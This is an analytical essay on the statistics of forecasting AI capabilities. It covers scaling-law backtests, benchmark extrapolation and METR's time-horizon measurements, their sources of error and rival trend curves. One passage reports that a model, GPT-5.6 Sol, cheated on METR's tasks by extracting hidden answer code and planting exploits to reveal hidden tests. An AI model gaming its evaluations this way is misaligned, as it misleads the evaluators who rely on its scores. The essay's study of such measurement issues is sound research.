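One of these sets, called Farseer, has 404 runs with models of 100 million to 6.4 billion parameters. For a backtest on compute, Videau and colleagues sorted runs into 14 groups by the number of training tokens per parameter. They held out the eight runs in each group that used the most compute and fitted both formulas to the rest. On the 112 held-out runs, the Chinchilla formula missed by 2.34% of the loss on average and the new formula by 0.60%. Both fits used the same runs, so the difference comes from the formula. Greater flexibility alone doesn't explain it, because a third formula, with nine parameters, had an error of 0.80%.

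They also fitted a simple curve of loss against compute to each group separately. These curves had an average error of 0.99%, less than half that of the Chinchilla formula, even though the formula was fitted to all the groups together and so had far more data. The pooled data contained a relation between model size and amount of text that the formula cannot represent.

A second test on the Farseer runs compares the benefit of a better formula with that of more data. The smaller data set contains only low-compute runs: small models trained on many different amounts of text, and models of many sizes trained briefly. The full set required about ten times as much compute. The table gives the average error as a percentage of the loss.

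| Data and formula | Larger models | More training text | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap runs, Chinchilla | 4.32 | 3.29 | 9.82 |
| Full set, Chinchilla | 1.48 | 1.98 | 2.46 |
| Cheap runs, new formula | 0.89 | 1.35 | 1.51 |
| Full set, new formula | 0.47 | 0.88 | 2.31 |

In all three tests, the new formula did better with only the low-compute runs than the Chinchilla formula did with the full set. The extra data helped the Chinchilla formula a great deal, partly because the full set includes runs closer to the targets.

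The remaining error looks like bias. When Videau and colleagues repeated the Chinchilla fit on five selections from the full set, the error for models with more training text averaged 1.98%, with a standard deviation of only 0.08 points. Resampling would therefore have led a forecaster to think the fit was very precise. Checking the fit within the range of the data would not have revealed the problem either, since the formula explained 99.5% of the variation there.

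The new formula is also biased in the last column, where fitting it to the full set produced a larger error than fitting it to the low-compute runs, although that test has only seven target runs. It is also barely more accurate than the Chinchilla formula in that column. On two other data sets, including the original Chinchilla measurements, k was between 0.77 and 0.90 and the two formulas were about equally accurate. The gain from changing the formula therefore depends on how strongly model size and training text interact in the models being studied.

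The floor is again the least certain part. On the full Farseer set, the Chinchilla formula puts it at 0.45 and the new formula at 0.03. Videau and colleagues don't take the lower value literally, because none of the runs is large enough for the loss to level off. The estimate here depends on the choice of formula, whereas in the experiments by Lourie and colleagues it depended on which runs were sampled. More small runs would reduce only the uncertainty from sampling.

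### From loss to a benchmark score

Capability forecasts usually need benchmark scores, which can behave very differently from the loss. Lourie and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Lourie, Hu and Cho in which as few as 39% of tasks scaled reliably. Researchers have found tasks on which scores jump suddenly, larger models do worse, or scores fall and then recover.

Small models' scores often provide little information about when scores will begin to rise. On a test with four options per question, a model that guesses scores about 25%. If every small model scores close to 25%, training hundreds more will measure the guessing rate more precisely without showing how much compute a model needs to do better.

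One way around this is to forecast the loss first and then convert it into a score. This can work well for models trained on the same text, because models with equal loss tend to have similar abilities even when they differ in size or architecture. Lourie and colleagues found that their two designs followed the same relation between loss and accuracy. But the relation changes when the training text does, and developers often change the text from one model to the next.

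The conversion also magnifies errors wherever the score rises steeply. Suppose accuracy rises by 20 points while the loss falls by 5%. A 2.34% error in the loss, like the Chinchilla formula's in the backtest, then becomes an error of about 9 points in accuracy, and a 0.60% error becomes one of about 2.4 points.

Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models*, skipped the loss and fitted scores directly to compute. They used Pythia, a public family of eight models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters, and took eight checkpoints per size. Each model wrote out answers to 128 school mathematics problems from a benchmark called GSM8K. The score was the pass rate, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem is correct. They fitted the formula

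−log(pass rate) = E + A/C^α

where C is training compute and E, A and α take different values for each k.

The backtest used the fully trained 12-billion-parameter model as the target, fitted the formula to checkpoints below a compute limit and then raised the limit step by step. With 1 or 100 attempts per problem, the forecast became reliable once the largest checkpoint in the fit had at least about a hundredth of the target's compute. With 10,000 attempts, that checkpoint needed at least about a thirtieth. When the fit contained only smaller checkpoints, the errors were larger and the estimates of E, A and α were unstable.

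The lowest error with 1 or 100 attempts was about 10% of the negative logarithm of the pass rate. For a true pass rate of 10%, an error of that size would put the forecast between about 8% and 13%.

Schaeffer and colleagues also tried a formula with separate terms for model size and training text. It fitted the existing checkpoints more closely but hardly improved the forecast. Another formula used the probability that a model assigns to a correct written solution. Its estimated constants barely changed even when the fit used only checkpoints with about 100,000 times less compute than the target. Yet its forecasts were about as accurate as the others', so stable constants alone don't show that a forecast is good. A forecaster using this formula for a future model would first have to forecast that probability.

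The limit of two orders of magnitude comes from one model family and one target. Each time Schaeffer and colleagues raised the maximum compute, they both added checkpoints and moved closer to the target, so the backtest cannot separate the two effects. The limit also depends on the benchmark. On MATH, a harder set of competition problems, the estimate of α settled about three orders of magnitude below the target.

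### From compute to a date

A dated forecast from any of these formulas also needs a forecast of training compute. Suppose the compute used in the largest training runs quadruples each year. It then grows by two orders of magnitude in 3.3 years, so the Pythia result would allow a forecast about that far ahead if it held for current models.

The same assumption turns an error in loss into an error in time. Suppose half of the loss is above the floor and this half shrinks in proportion to compute^(−0.13), the rate implied by the Chinchilla fit to the full Farseer set. The Chinchilla formula's 2.34% error in loss then corresponds to a factor of about 1.4 in compute, or three months. The new formula's 0.60% error corresponds to less than one month.

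Changes in training methods can move the date much further. If better methods also cut the compute needed for a given score to a third each year, the gap of two orders of magnitude closes in 1.9 years instead of 3.3. The experiments cannot show how fast methods will improve, because the researchers deliberately kept the methods fixed. Their test errors therefore include almost none of the future noise that affects a forecast of real releases. The experiments also don't cover when developers choose to release a finished model, or the training they add after a model has learned to predict text. Many closed models have no public compute figures to put into such a formula.

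The Pythia fit shows how much the fixed methods matter. For a single attempt per problem, Schaeffer and colleagues estimated E at about 2, which means that the pass rate on GSM8K would never exceed about 14%, however much compute a developer used. Models trained with newer methods solve most of these problems at the first attempt. A forecaster who used this formula to predict when models would reach 50% would have concluded that they never would. More checkpoints from the same family could have made the estimated ceiling more precise, but it applied only to models trained the way Pythia was.

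## What extra runs, tasks and models add

A forecaster who works with released AI agents cannot train another model to fill a gap in the data, but can rerun agents on the same tasks, write new tasks, or wait for the next release and test it. To estimate how much each of these options matters to METR's time-horizon forecast, Kwa and colleagues perturbed their data in several ways, 10,000 times each, and recorded how far the forecast date of a one-month horizon moved.

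### The structure of METR's study

The 170 tasks come from three sets. Of these, 97 are HCAST problems in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, which take skilled people between one minute and 30 hours. Seven are RE-Bench machine-learning research problems of eight hours each. The other 66 take 30 seconds or less and extended the record back to GPT-2. Researchers used more than 800 human attempts, totalling 2,529 hours, to set the lengths of most tasks, and estimated the lengths of 21.

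Many tasks belong to families. In one family, models make crossword puzzles of different sizes, and a model that can make a small puzzle is more likely to succeed at a larger one. Kwa and colleagues therefore weighted each task in a family of n tasks by 1/√n, so four crossword tasks count as two.

Their bootstrap follows the same structure. It draws families at random, then tasks within those families, then runs within those tasks, and refits the trend each time. This produced the interval of 166 to 240 days for the doubling time. At those rates, the eight doublings from o1 to a one-month horizon would take 3.6 to 5.3 years. The bootstrap does not redraw the models, so the interval leaves out the uncertainty from having only twelve of them.

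### Six ways to disturb the date

For the sensitivity analysis, Kwa and colleagues varied one part of the study at a time. Resampling only the runs shows how much the forecast date depends on chance differences between runs of the same task. Beyond about eight runs per task, more runs do little to reduce this uncertainty. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, for example, GPT-5's outcome varied between runs on only a third of the tasks. Even if it had a 50% chance of success on each of those tasks, going from six runs per task to infinitely many would reduce the standard error of its success rate by about 4%, while doubling the number of tasks would reduce it by 29%.

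Resampling the tasks shows how much uncertainty comes from having a limited number of them. A new crossword task would reduce this uncertainty less than a task from a new family would, because its result would partly repeat those of the other crossword tasks.

Resampling the models with replacement tests how much the line depends on particular releases. With twelve models, each one is missing from about 35% of the samples, so many of the fitted lines leave out GPT-2 or o3, the models at the two ends of the record. o3 had a horizon of 110 minutes, well above the long-run line. Starting from o3 and doubling every 207 days gives a one-month horizon around the end of 2028, about half a year earlier than the fitted line does.

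Another test combined ten choices of weighting and regularization, the penalty that makes the success curves shallower. The trend was not sensitive to these choices. But the penalty ranged from 0.01 to 0.2 and was never zero, so the test did not include the change METR made when it corrected its code in March 2026.

Kwa and colleagues also multiplied each task's length by a random factor based on how much human completion times vary. METR reported in its January note that this had minimal impact. Independent errors tend to average out. If 30 tasks near a model's horizon each had a typical error of a factor of two, the average error would be about 0.18 doublings, or 38 days at the long-run pace. If all 30 were off by a factor of two in the same direction, the forecast date would shift by 207 days.

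The last comparison changes the period the data covers. With only the models from 2024 and 2025, about half the probability falls in late 2026 and 2027, before the 80% interval from the full record begins. More model releases would help a forecaster decide which period to use, but more runs or tasks would not.

The paper gives that 80% interval as mid-2028 to mid-2031 in its introduction but as mid-2028 to mid-2030 in its discussion. The stated width of about two years fits the second range.

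The interval does not account for differences between test tasks and real work. To examine this, Kwa and colleagues rated the HCAST and RE-Bench tasks on 16 features that make work messy, such as a changing environment or a limited resource. The average task had 3.2 of these features, and none had more than eight. Writing a good research paper would have nine to fifteen. At a given task length, each extra feature lowered the success rate by about eight percentage points.

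Success rates rose about as fast on the messier half of the tasks as on the cleaner half. This is some evidence that messiness lowers the level of the trend more than its slope. But the study has no tasks in the range of messiness where much real work lies, and resampling the existing tasks cannot show how models perform there.

### An error that all the models share

Each model's horizon is uncertain by roughly a factor of two in either direction, yet the doubling time is uncertain by only about 19%, because an easy sample of tasks raises every model's horizon together. In logarithms to base 2, the measured horizon of model i is

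log₂(measured horizonᵢ) = log₂(true horizonᵢ) + c + eᵢ

where c is the error that all the models share and eᵢ is the model's own error. The slope of a fitted line depends only on differences between models, so c cancels. But it raises the whole line, which then meets a fixed threshold c doubling times too early.

Testing more models does not reduce c, the error that all the models share. If the 95% range runs from half the estimate to double it, the standard error is about half a doubling. Suppose all of that error is shared, and each model also has its own error of 0.3 doublings. With twelve models, the height of the line at its midpoint would then have a standard error of 105 days, converted from doublings at the long-run pace. With 48 models, it would still be 104 days. With twelve models and four times as many independent tasks, it would fall to about 55 days, even if the models' own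 errors stayed the same.

In practice the errors cancel only partly. If the errors of two models each have a standard deviation of s and a correlation of r, the error in the difference between the models has a standard deviation of s√(2(1 − r)). Kwa and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.73 between models in which tasks they complete. If the errors had the same correlation, this standard deviation would be 0.73s, about half its value for independent errors. The true correlation of the errors is probably lower, because some of the 0.73 comes from long tasks being hard for every model, which the success curve already accounts for. METR's January note describes the error bars for comparisons between models as only "a bit smaller".

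GPT-2 and o3 share almost no useful tasks. GPT-2's horizon of two seconds depends on the very short tasks, since Kwa and colleagues assigned it a score of zero on the longer ones, while o3's depends on tasks of an hour or more. An error in one set of tasks therefore does not cancel between the two models. The length of the record limits the effect of such an error on the slope. According to the January note, it is unimportant whether GPT-2's true horizon was half a second or three seconds. o3's horizon of 110 minutes is 13.7 doublings above half a second and 11.1 above three seconds. The slope of a line through GPT-2 and o3 alone would change by less than a quarter, and including the other ten models reduces the effect.

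A similar error can do far more harm when the record is short. Kwa and colleagues repeated their analysis on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software issues for which annotators had estimated the time a fix would take. They found a doubling time of around 70 days, compared with 143 days for 2024 models on METR's own tasks. The annotators' estimates probably explain much of the gap. For issues in the shortest category, the estimates correspond to about four minutes, but METR's contractors averaged 33 minutes on the four they tried. On two issues estimated at one to four hours, the contractors' times were close to the estimates.

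As a result, the horizons of weak models came out far too short. Claude 3 Opus had a horizon of 6.4 minutes on METR's tasks and 0.8 minutes on SWE-bench Verified, while o1 had horizons of 39 and 51 minutes. The trend looked steeper because the error shrank as models improved. Six timed issues are too few to measure this error well, but more issues with the same kind of estimate would have made the 70-day figure more precise without making it more accurate.

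### Whose time counts

Human times are another source of shared error. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), an independent reanalysis, carried the uncertainty in these times through to the horizons and the doubling time. The confidence intervals for the horizons widened by 14%, and the doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation. But a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people shifted the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. At the long-run pace, that shift moves the forecast date by about eight months.

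The reanalysis also included failed human attempts, which METR leaves out when it calculates a task's length. This raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, enough to bring the one-month date forward by two and a half to four months at the long-run pace. METR left them out because many people lacked the right expertise or gave up early, in part because the payment scheme rewarded giving up quickly. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR had assigned stronger people to harder tasks. If it had, the recorded times would be too short mainly for longer tasks, and the doubling time could be wrong as well.

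The choice of reference group shifts the forecast more. Kwa and colleagues compared METR's contractors with the people who maintained one of METR's own code repositories. On the four issues that both groups attempted, contractors took roughly 5 to 18 times as long, a difference that timing more contractors would not reveal. The models' results fitted the contractors' times better. But a forecaster may mean a month of work by someone who already knows the project. If so, and if these ratios hold for longer work, the horizon is 5 to 18 times shorter and the date is 1.3 to 2.4 years later.

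The required success rate has a similar effect. The 80% horizon doubles every 204 days, almost the same rate as the 50% horizon, but is four to six times shorter. A forecast that requires 80% success on month-long tasks therefore gives a date 1.1 to 1.5 years later than one that requires 50%. Measuring horizons at still higher success rates takes far more data. METR estimates in its January note that a 99% horizon would require about 300 highly diverse tasks in each range of lengths, with hardly any faulty ones.

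### Why short tasks stop helping

A run contributes most to the estimate of a horizon when its result is hard to predict. In the success curve, the information that one run provides about the logarithm of the horizon is β²p(1 − p), where p is the chance of success and β is the steepness of the curve. With a β of 1, it falls off as follows:

| Task length | Chance of success | Information compared with a task at the horizon |
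|---|---|---|
| Equal to the horizon | 50% | 100% |
| A quarter of the horizon | 80% | 64% |
| A sixteenth | 94% | 22% |
| A sixty-fourth | 98% | 6% |

For a model with a 16-hour horizon, the last row corresponds to a 15-minute task. The 66 shortest tasks, which take 30 seconds or less, together provide at most about a seventh as much information as one task at the model's horizon. They add almost nothing to the measurement of a current model, though they were essential for measuring GPT-2.

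Short tasks also leave the steepness of the curve, β, uncertain. If a model completes 80% of four-hour tasks, its horizon is 16 hours if β is 1 and 64 hours if β is 0.5. A tester needs longer tasks to tell these apart. At 16 hours, the steeper curve predicts 50% success and the shallower one 67%. If each task is effectively a pass or a fail, the tester needs about 36 independent tasks of that length for the gap to equal two standard errors. METR's enlarged suite has 31 tasks of eight hours or longer, and fewer of 16 hours or longer.

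*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports METR's estimate that Claude Opus 4.6 has a time horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, doesn't take the 12-hour figure literally, because there are few very long tasks and the human completion times for those tasks are more often guesses. The interval extends further above the estimate (a factor of 5.5) than below it (a factor of 2.3) because few tasks are longer than the model's horizon, so the data do little to rule out a very high value.

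That interval spans 3.6 doublings. A forecaster who started from this model alone would get forecast dates spanning about two years at 207 days per doubling, or about eleven months at 89. The early version of Claude Mythos Preview is beyond the range that METR considers reliable, so its result is effectively a lower bound of 16 hours. For a given doubling time, a lower bound limits how late the forecast date can be, but not how early.

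### More runs cannot settle what counts as success

In June 2026, METR (2026) began to measure OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on the same suite, but the result depended heavily on how METR detected and treated cheating. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that a task forbids. It detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with its ReAct agent software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In another, it put exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about hidden tests.

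A tester can count runs in which a model cheats as failures, count them as successes or leave them out. Suppose that, on tasks of a certain length, a model succeeds honestly in 40% of runs, cheats in 20% and fails in the rest. The three rules then give success rates of 40%, 60% and 50%, respectively. With a β of 1, the highest implied horizon is 2.25 times the lowest. That difference moves a forecast date by eight months if the horizon doubles every 207 days, and by three and a half months if it doubles every 89 days.

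Repeating the runs would make all three figures more precise without bringing them closer together. New tasks that are harder to exploit would reduce the disagreement, as would settling what the forecast is meant to predict. Someone interested in useful work has good reason to count cheating as failure, but that choice may understate what the model could have done without cheating.

### Repeating tasks and building longer ones

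Another round of runs takes fairly little time. METR could in theory finish a full set for a new model in about a day, but it takes at least one to two weeks in practice because the software breaks, tasks need repairs and people have to check suspicious runs. In an August 2026 copy of METR's chart, Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 still had no time horizon.

New long tasks take far more human time to add. In HCAST and RE-Bench, 286 of 558 human attempts succeeded, and the success rate was often below half on longer tasks. Suppose METR wanted three successful human attempts at each of 36 tasks of 16 hours, and half of all attempts succeeded. If every attempt ran its full length, this would take 3,456 hours, more than all the human timing in the original study. The total would be lower if people gave up early and higher if they failed more often.

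Estimating the lengths would avoid most of this cost, but the estimates might be consistently too high or too low. Joining short tasks together doesn't make a long one. METR counts a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because many people could work on them separately. In a long task, later steps have to depend on earlier ones, as in debugging a complex system where each repair exposes another fault.

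METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) acknowledges that most tasks behind the original horizon took people eight hours or less, and concludes that METR has to build more tasks. METR's later evaluations also use other kinds of tasks. In September, METR (2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5 over ten business days on five tasks, including a constrained version of a competition to train a small language model quickly and a test of reasoning about conceptual arguments. Such tasks can be closer to AI researchers' work, but five of them support only a rough average. If each were scored as pass or fail, the standard error of the success rate could be as large as 22 percentage points.

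METR's broader update in November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), evaluated public models on abilities relevant to AI research. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which draws on MIT Technology Review, the new suite includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Some capabilities continued to improve exponentially, but models were weaker at tasks that require judgement. For example, when models had to design new AI evaluations, METR's staff considered none of the designs useful.

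The longer tasks address the shortage at the top of the scale, and the open-ended ones a possible bias. That bias could arise because nearly all the earlier tasks were scored automatically, and developers can train models directly on work that a program can check. People have to grade the open-ended tasks, so repeating them takes METR more human work.

OpenAI's internal figures suggest how large the bias might be. Its *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that between March and October 2026 the share of the company's research tasks that agents completed unaided rose from 23% to 46% for tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. A success curve through the middle of each range gives a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes in March and a little over two hours in October. The horizon therefore doubled in roughly five months, which is within the range of METR's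 estimates for software tasks.

METR had already measured Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours in February, more than five times the October figure. The comparison is rough because it involves different developers, only two ranges of task length, and OpenAI's own estimates of both difficulty and success. But if the gap stayed fivefold and growth continued at that pace, a date based on METR's software tasks would be about a year too early for OpenAI's research work.

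## What rival models of the same data show

A forecaster can get a different date from the same METR results by changing either the formula that turns passes and failures into a time horizon or the curve that extends the horizons into the future. Resampling the data does not show the effect of either change.

### Five horizons for one model

In its March 2026 post on modelling assumptions, METR explained the mistake that had raised its recent horizon estimates by up to 20%. METR estimates a model's horizon h and the steepness β of its success curve by finding the values that make the observed passes and failures most likely. Until 3 March, its code also subtracted a penalty of β² from the quantity it maximised.

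The mistake made the curves shallower, which lengthened the estimated horizons of strong models but shortened those of weak ones, because most of the evidence about a weak model comes from tasks longer than its horizon. This made the trend slightly too steep.

METR then reanalysed the results of Claude Opus 4.6, which had the longest horizon at the time. The last two columns show, for two doubling times, how many months later a forecast that starts from Claude Opus 4.6 would reach a given threshold.

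| Analysis | 50% horizon | Delay at 207 days per doubling | Delay at 89 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrected standard analysis | 11 h 59 min | – | – |
| Count all tasks under 15 minutes as successes | 9 h | 2.8 | 1.2 |
| Adjust for errors in task lengths | 7 h 38 min | 4.4 | 1.9 |
| Leave out public tasks | 7 h 11 min | 5.0 | 2.2 |
| Leave out public tasks and adjust for errors | 5 h 20 min | 7.9 | 3.4 |

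The 9-hour figure shows how much a few failures on easy tasks matter. The success curve gives a strong model almost no chance of failing a one-minute task. If that chance is one in a thousand, a failure lowers the log-likelihood ten times as much as a failure at even odds. A flatter curve avoids this large drop but crosses 50% at a longer task length. More runs would not help, since a model that reliably fails some easy tasks would fail them again.

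METR also tried about ten other curves, some with a ceiling on reliability and some with no fixed formula. Their 50% horizons for Opus 4.6 differed by a factor of about 1.5. When METR tested the curves on task families left out of the fit, an S-shaped curve with the same steepness for every model predicted the results best.

Ududec (2025) asks in *Toy Models for Task-Horizon Scaling* why 50% and 80% horizons double at the same rate. A shared steepness would explain this. In METR's formula, the 80% horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β), where h is the 50% horizon and β is the steepness. If β is the same for every model, the 80% horizon is a fixed fraction of the 50% horizon, so their doubling times must match and the 80% trend is not independent evidence for the 50% trend.

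About 15% of METR's tasks are public. Leaving them out changed most models' horizons by 5 to 10% but cut the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 by 40%, almost entirely because of a few long RE-Bench problems. On four of these, Opus 4.5 had succeeded in 0% to 50% of its attempts, and Opus 4.6 succeeded in 86% to 100%. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and METR's simple checks found no sign that the model had memorised them. METR suspects that Opus 4.6 is simply good at optimisation problems, and that a handful of tasks can move a horizon this far.

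Errors in task lengths are harder to correct. METR estimates that 80% of individual human times are within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of researchers' estimates within a factor of four. The tasks recorded as longest therefore disproportionately include ones whose recorded lengths are too high, which lengthens the horizons of models that can do them.

To measure this bias, METR added more random error to the task lengths, recorded how the horizons changed, and extrapolated that relation back to zero error. The adjustment lowered the horizon of Opus 4.6 by 36%. METR's best guess for frontier models is a reduction of about 30%, but it cannot rule out anything from no reduction to 60%. The errors had little effect on models before Opus 4.5. This helps to explain why Kwa and colleagues saw almost no change when they perturbed task lengths in their original study, since none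 of their models was near the end of the task range.

Because these choices mostly affect the newest models, they can also change the slope of the trend. Suppose a forecaster draws a line through only GPT-5, which has a three-hour horizon, and Opus 4.6, released six months later. With the standard 12-hour horizon for Opus 4.6, the doubling time is three months. With the 7-hour horizon from private tasks, the doubling time is nearly five months, and the forecast date for a one-month horizon is ten months later. Using more models would reduce the effect.

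*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) warned that the apparent acceleration in early 2026 might be a statistical artefact. GPT-5.2 had a horizon of about six hours, and Opus 4.6, released two months later, had twice that. If horizons double every four months, two months of progress from GPT-5.2 would give a horizon of 8.5 hours. Opus 4.6's horizon is well above 8.5 hours when measured on all tasks, but below it when measured on private tasks alone.

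### Task length and difficulty

METR's formula assumes that each doubling of a task's length makes it harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, dropped this assumption. They used METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 models and fitted

log(p/(1 − p)) = α − β f(log₂ t)

where p is the chance of success, t is the task's length for humans, α is the model's ability, and β is the same for every model. The function f converts length into difficulty. METR's formula makes f a straight line, while Nguyen and Fithian let it bend as long as it never falls.

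They found that f is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes and close to straight elsewhere. Extending the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

A second version allowed individual tasks and task families to be harder or easier than their length suggests, and it no longer treated runs of the same task as independent. If runs were independent, an AI model would pass all or fail all of its runs on about 60% of tasks, but in METR's data it does so on 83%.

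Nguyen and Fithian tested both versions on task families left out of the fit, using twelve combinations of scoring rules and weights. Both did better than the straight-line version with shared steepness on all twelve. Most of the gain came from models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, and for most individual models the difference was too small to be sure of. The fits were nearly identical for the strongest models, so replacing the straight-line version hardly changes the starting point of a forecast made today.

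Their ability scores, after rescaling, match METR's published horizons almost exactly (R² = 0.996). METR's chart therefore seems to be a good record of progress in ability, even where the conversion into human time is wrong. That conversion is needed to forecast when models can do a month-long task, but not to forecast when ability will reach some level.

Nguyen and Fithian see no reason to assume that f stays straight beyond 30 hours, where METR's tasks end. Suppose ability keeps rising at the rate that now doubles the horizon every 207 days. If f does stay straight, going from 30 to 167 hours, or 2.5 doublings, would take 17 months. It would take 8 months if difficulty rises half as fast per doubling in that range, and 34 months if it rises twice as fast. No analysis of tasks under 30 hours can show which is right.

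Ududec found other patterns that METR's formula misses. After he subtracted its predictions from the results, some groups of models still tended to do unexpectedly well or badly on the same tasks, and some groups of tasks showed similar patterns across models. He then treated a long task as a chain of steps that must all succeed, so the chance of success is the product of the chances at each step. Under this formula, the groups of models disappeared but the groups of tasks remained.

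### An 80% horizon of 5 or 42 minutes

Moss (2026), in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, reanalysed METR's data with a model that jointly estimates each AI model's ability and each task's difficulty. Moss distinguishes between two meanings of an 80% horizon, which can be the task length at which a model has an 80% chance of completing a task of typical difficulty, or the length at which it completes 80% of all tasks of that length. The two definitions agree at 50%, but at 80% the second gives a shorter horizon because the hardest tasks lower the average success rate more than the easiest ones raise it.

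METR estimates an 80% horizon of 42 minutes for what appears to be Claude Opus 4.5, while Moss's model gives about 110 minutes under the first definition and 5 minutes under the second. In Moss's results, switching from the first definition to the second delays the forecast date for a one-month 80% horizon by 20 months if growth is exponential and by 11 to 14 months if it accelerates, although Moss estimates that the switch delays a forecast by no more than about a year.

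METR researchers replied that their curve already includes both easy and hard tasks of each length, so their figure should be close to the second definition. A similar model built by a statistician who works with METR gave 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's, rather than several times shorter. The statistician suspected that the gap came from tasks whose lengths METR had only estimated. Moss's model treats every recorded length as exact, so an error in a length looks like a real difference in difficulty and shortens the 80% horizon. Resolving the disagreement would take more human timings rather than more AI runs.

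### Four curves through the same results

Moss also fitted four curves of ability over time: a straight line, a quadratic, a power law (which can bend either way), and an S-curve with a ceiling. The main analysis covers only models in METR's enlarged suite, up to GPT-5.2. The straight line implies that the horizon grows exponentially, doubling every 4.3 months (95% interval 3.7 to 5.1).

| Curve | Average date for one month (95% interval) | Average date for 125 years (95% interval) |
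|---|---|---|
| Straight line | Sep 2028 (Mar 2028 – May 2029) | Jul 2032 (Jun 2031 – Oct 2033) |
| Power law | Jan 2028 (May 2027 – Jan 2029) | Jun 2030 (Dec 2028 – Jan 2033) |
| Quadratic | Nov 2027 (Mar 2027 – Oct 2028) | Dec 2029 (Jul 2028 – Mar 2032) |
| S-curve | Almost never | Almost never |

The average dates from the first three curves are ten months apart for a one-month horizon and 31 months apart for a 125-year horizon. Yet all four curves fit the data almost equally well. Moss scored them on how well they predicted each observation from the rest, and the scores differed by at most about six points. This test is weak evidence of forecast accuracy, because most of the omitted results come from models released between others in the data. A curve can predict those results well and still be wrong about models released after the last one in the data.

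Moss also tried a curve in which the horizon becomes infinite at a finite date. The data barely moved the estimate of that date from where Moss's prior assumptions had put it, so they contained almost no information about it. Moss acknowledges that the intervals in the table are too narrow, because the analysis treats human times as exact.

A METR researcher objected that the record goes back to GPT-2 in 2019 and guessed that a straight line or a slightly accelerating power law would best fit the whole period. Moss refitted the four curves to all the models, and their scores then differed by only about three points. None of the curves followed the change of pace around 2024 well. The longer record did not settle the shape of the trend, partly because none of the curves allowed for a sudden change in slope.

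### The case for an S-curve

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) argue in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* that METR's data supports a coming plateau about as well as continued exponential growth. They used the horizons of 15 frontier models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which OpenAI released in November 2025.

Kwa and colleagues give several reasons for choosing an exponential. A straight line explained 98% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon. An exponential fitted far better than linear growth or a hyperbolic curve, which becomes infinite at a finite date. When they fitted an S-curve, its inflection point, where growth in hours starts to slow down, was far in the future.

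Ge and colleagues fitted an S-curve to the same kind of data and put its inflection point at 6 June 2025, already in the past. The S-curve's typical error was about 5 minutes, compared with 18 minutes for METR's exponential. But Ge and colleagues minimised errors in the horizon itself, while METR minimised errors in its logarithm.

This difference largely determines which models affect the fitted curve. A 10% error on a three-hour horizon is 18 minutes, which adds 324 to the sum of squared errors. Estimating GPT-4's four-minute horizon at eight minutes adds only 16. In logarithms, the GPT-4 error counts about 50 times as much as the error on the three-hour horizon. The S-curve of Ge and colleagues therefore depends almost entirely on the few latest models, while METR's line depends on all of them.

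It probably also explains why the two groups disagreed about the inflection. On a logarithmic scale, an S-curve grows fastest at the start and then only slows. In METR's data, growth speeds up around 2024, so the S-curve that best fits the logarithms is one still in its early, nearly exponential phase, with its inflection far in the future.

Ge and colleagues also proposed a second model with separate S-curves for a model's base ability and its reasoning:

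h = γ₁ × base × (1 + γ₂ × reasoning)

The reasoning term is zero for models without reasoning training. On this account, base ability grew quickly until it began to level off, and reasoning then kept the overall horizon rising. The paper estimates the inflection at November 2024 for base ability and June 2026 for reasoning. It also proves that a product of several evenly spaced S-curves grows exponentially at first and levels off after the last inflection. It argues that continued exponential growth requires new breakthroughs to arrive as old ones run out.

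The two-part model had a typical error of about 14 minutes, worse than the single S-curve but better than METR's exponential. Ge and colleagues admit that this is not a rigorous test. They judged every curve on the same data they used to fit it, their models had more parameters than METR's, and the models were fitted to minimise different errors. They consider both a plateau and continued exponential growth plausible.

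### What the 2026 models add

The single S-curve has already failed, because measured horizons have passed its ceiling. Such a curve levels off at twice its value at the inflection, which in this case is June 2025. o3 came out seven weeks before that with a horizon of 110 minutes, so the ceiling should be near four hours. METR's 95% interval for Opus 4.6 starts at 5.3 hours, and even the lowest horizon in the table of reanalyses is 5 hours 20 minutes. METR had changed its task suite in the meantime, but it reported a horizon of at least 16 hours for the early version of Claude Mythos Preview.

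The two-part model is not much more accurate, because its forecast stays close to METR's exponential until about July 2026, and that exponential was also too low. Starting from o1 and doubling every 207 days gives a horizon of only 2.7 hours in February 2026. The 2026 results are evidence against both an early plateau and the constant long-run pace of 2019–2025. They fit better with the faster trend since 2024, or with a curve that bends upwards.

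Unreleased models provide further evidence of acceleration. Rodriguez reports in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data, which included three models stronger than any public one. METR estimated that, as of October 2026, Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. Anthropic redacted much of the reasoning about causes, so outsiders cannot fully check it.

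*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* notes that the data from public models alone could be explained by a single jump at Claude Mythos, followed by a return to the old pace. Adding the latest internal models made that explanation hard to defend and raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 times to 1.9.

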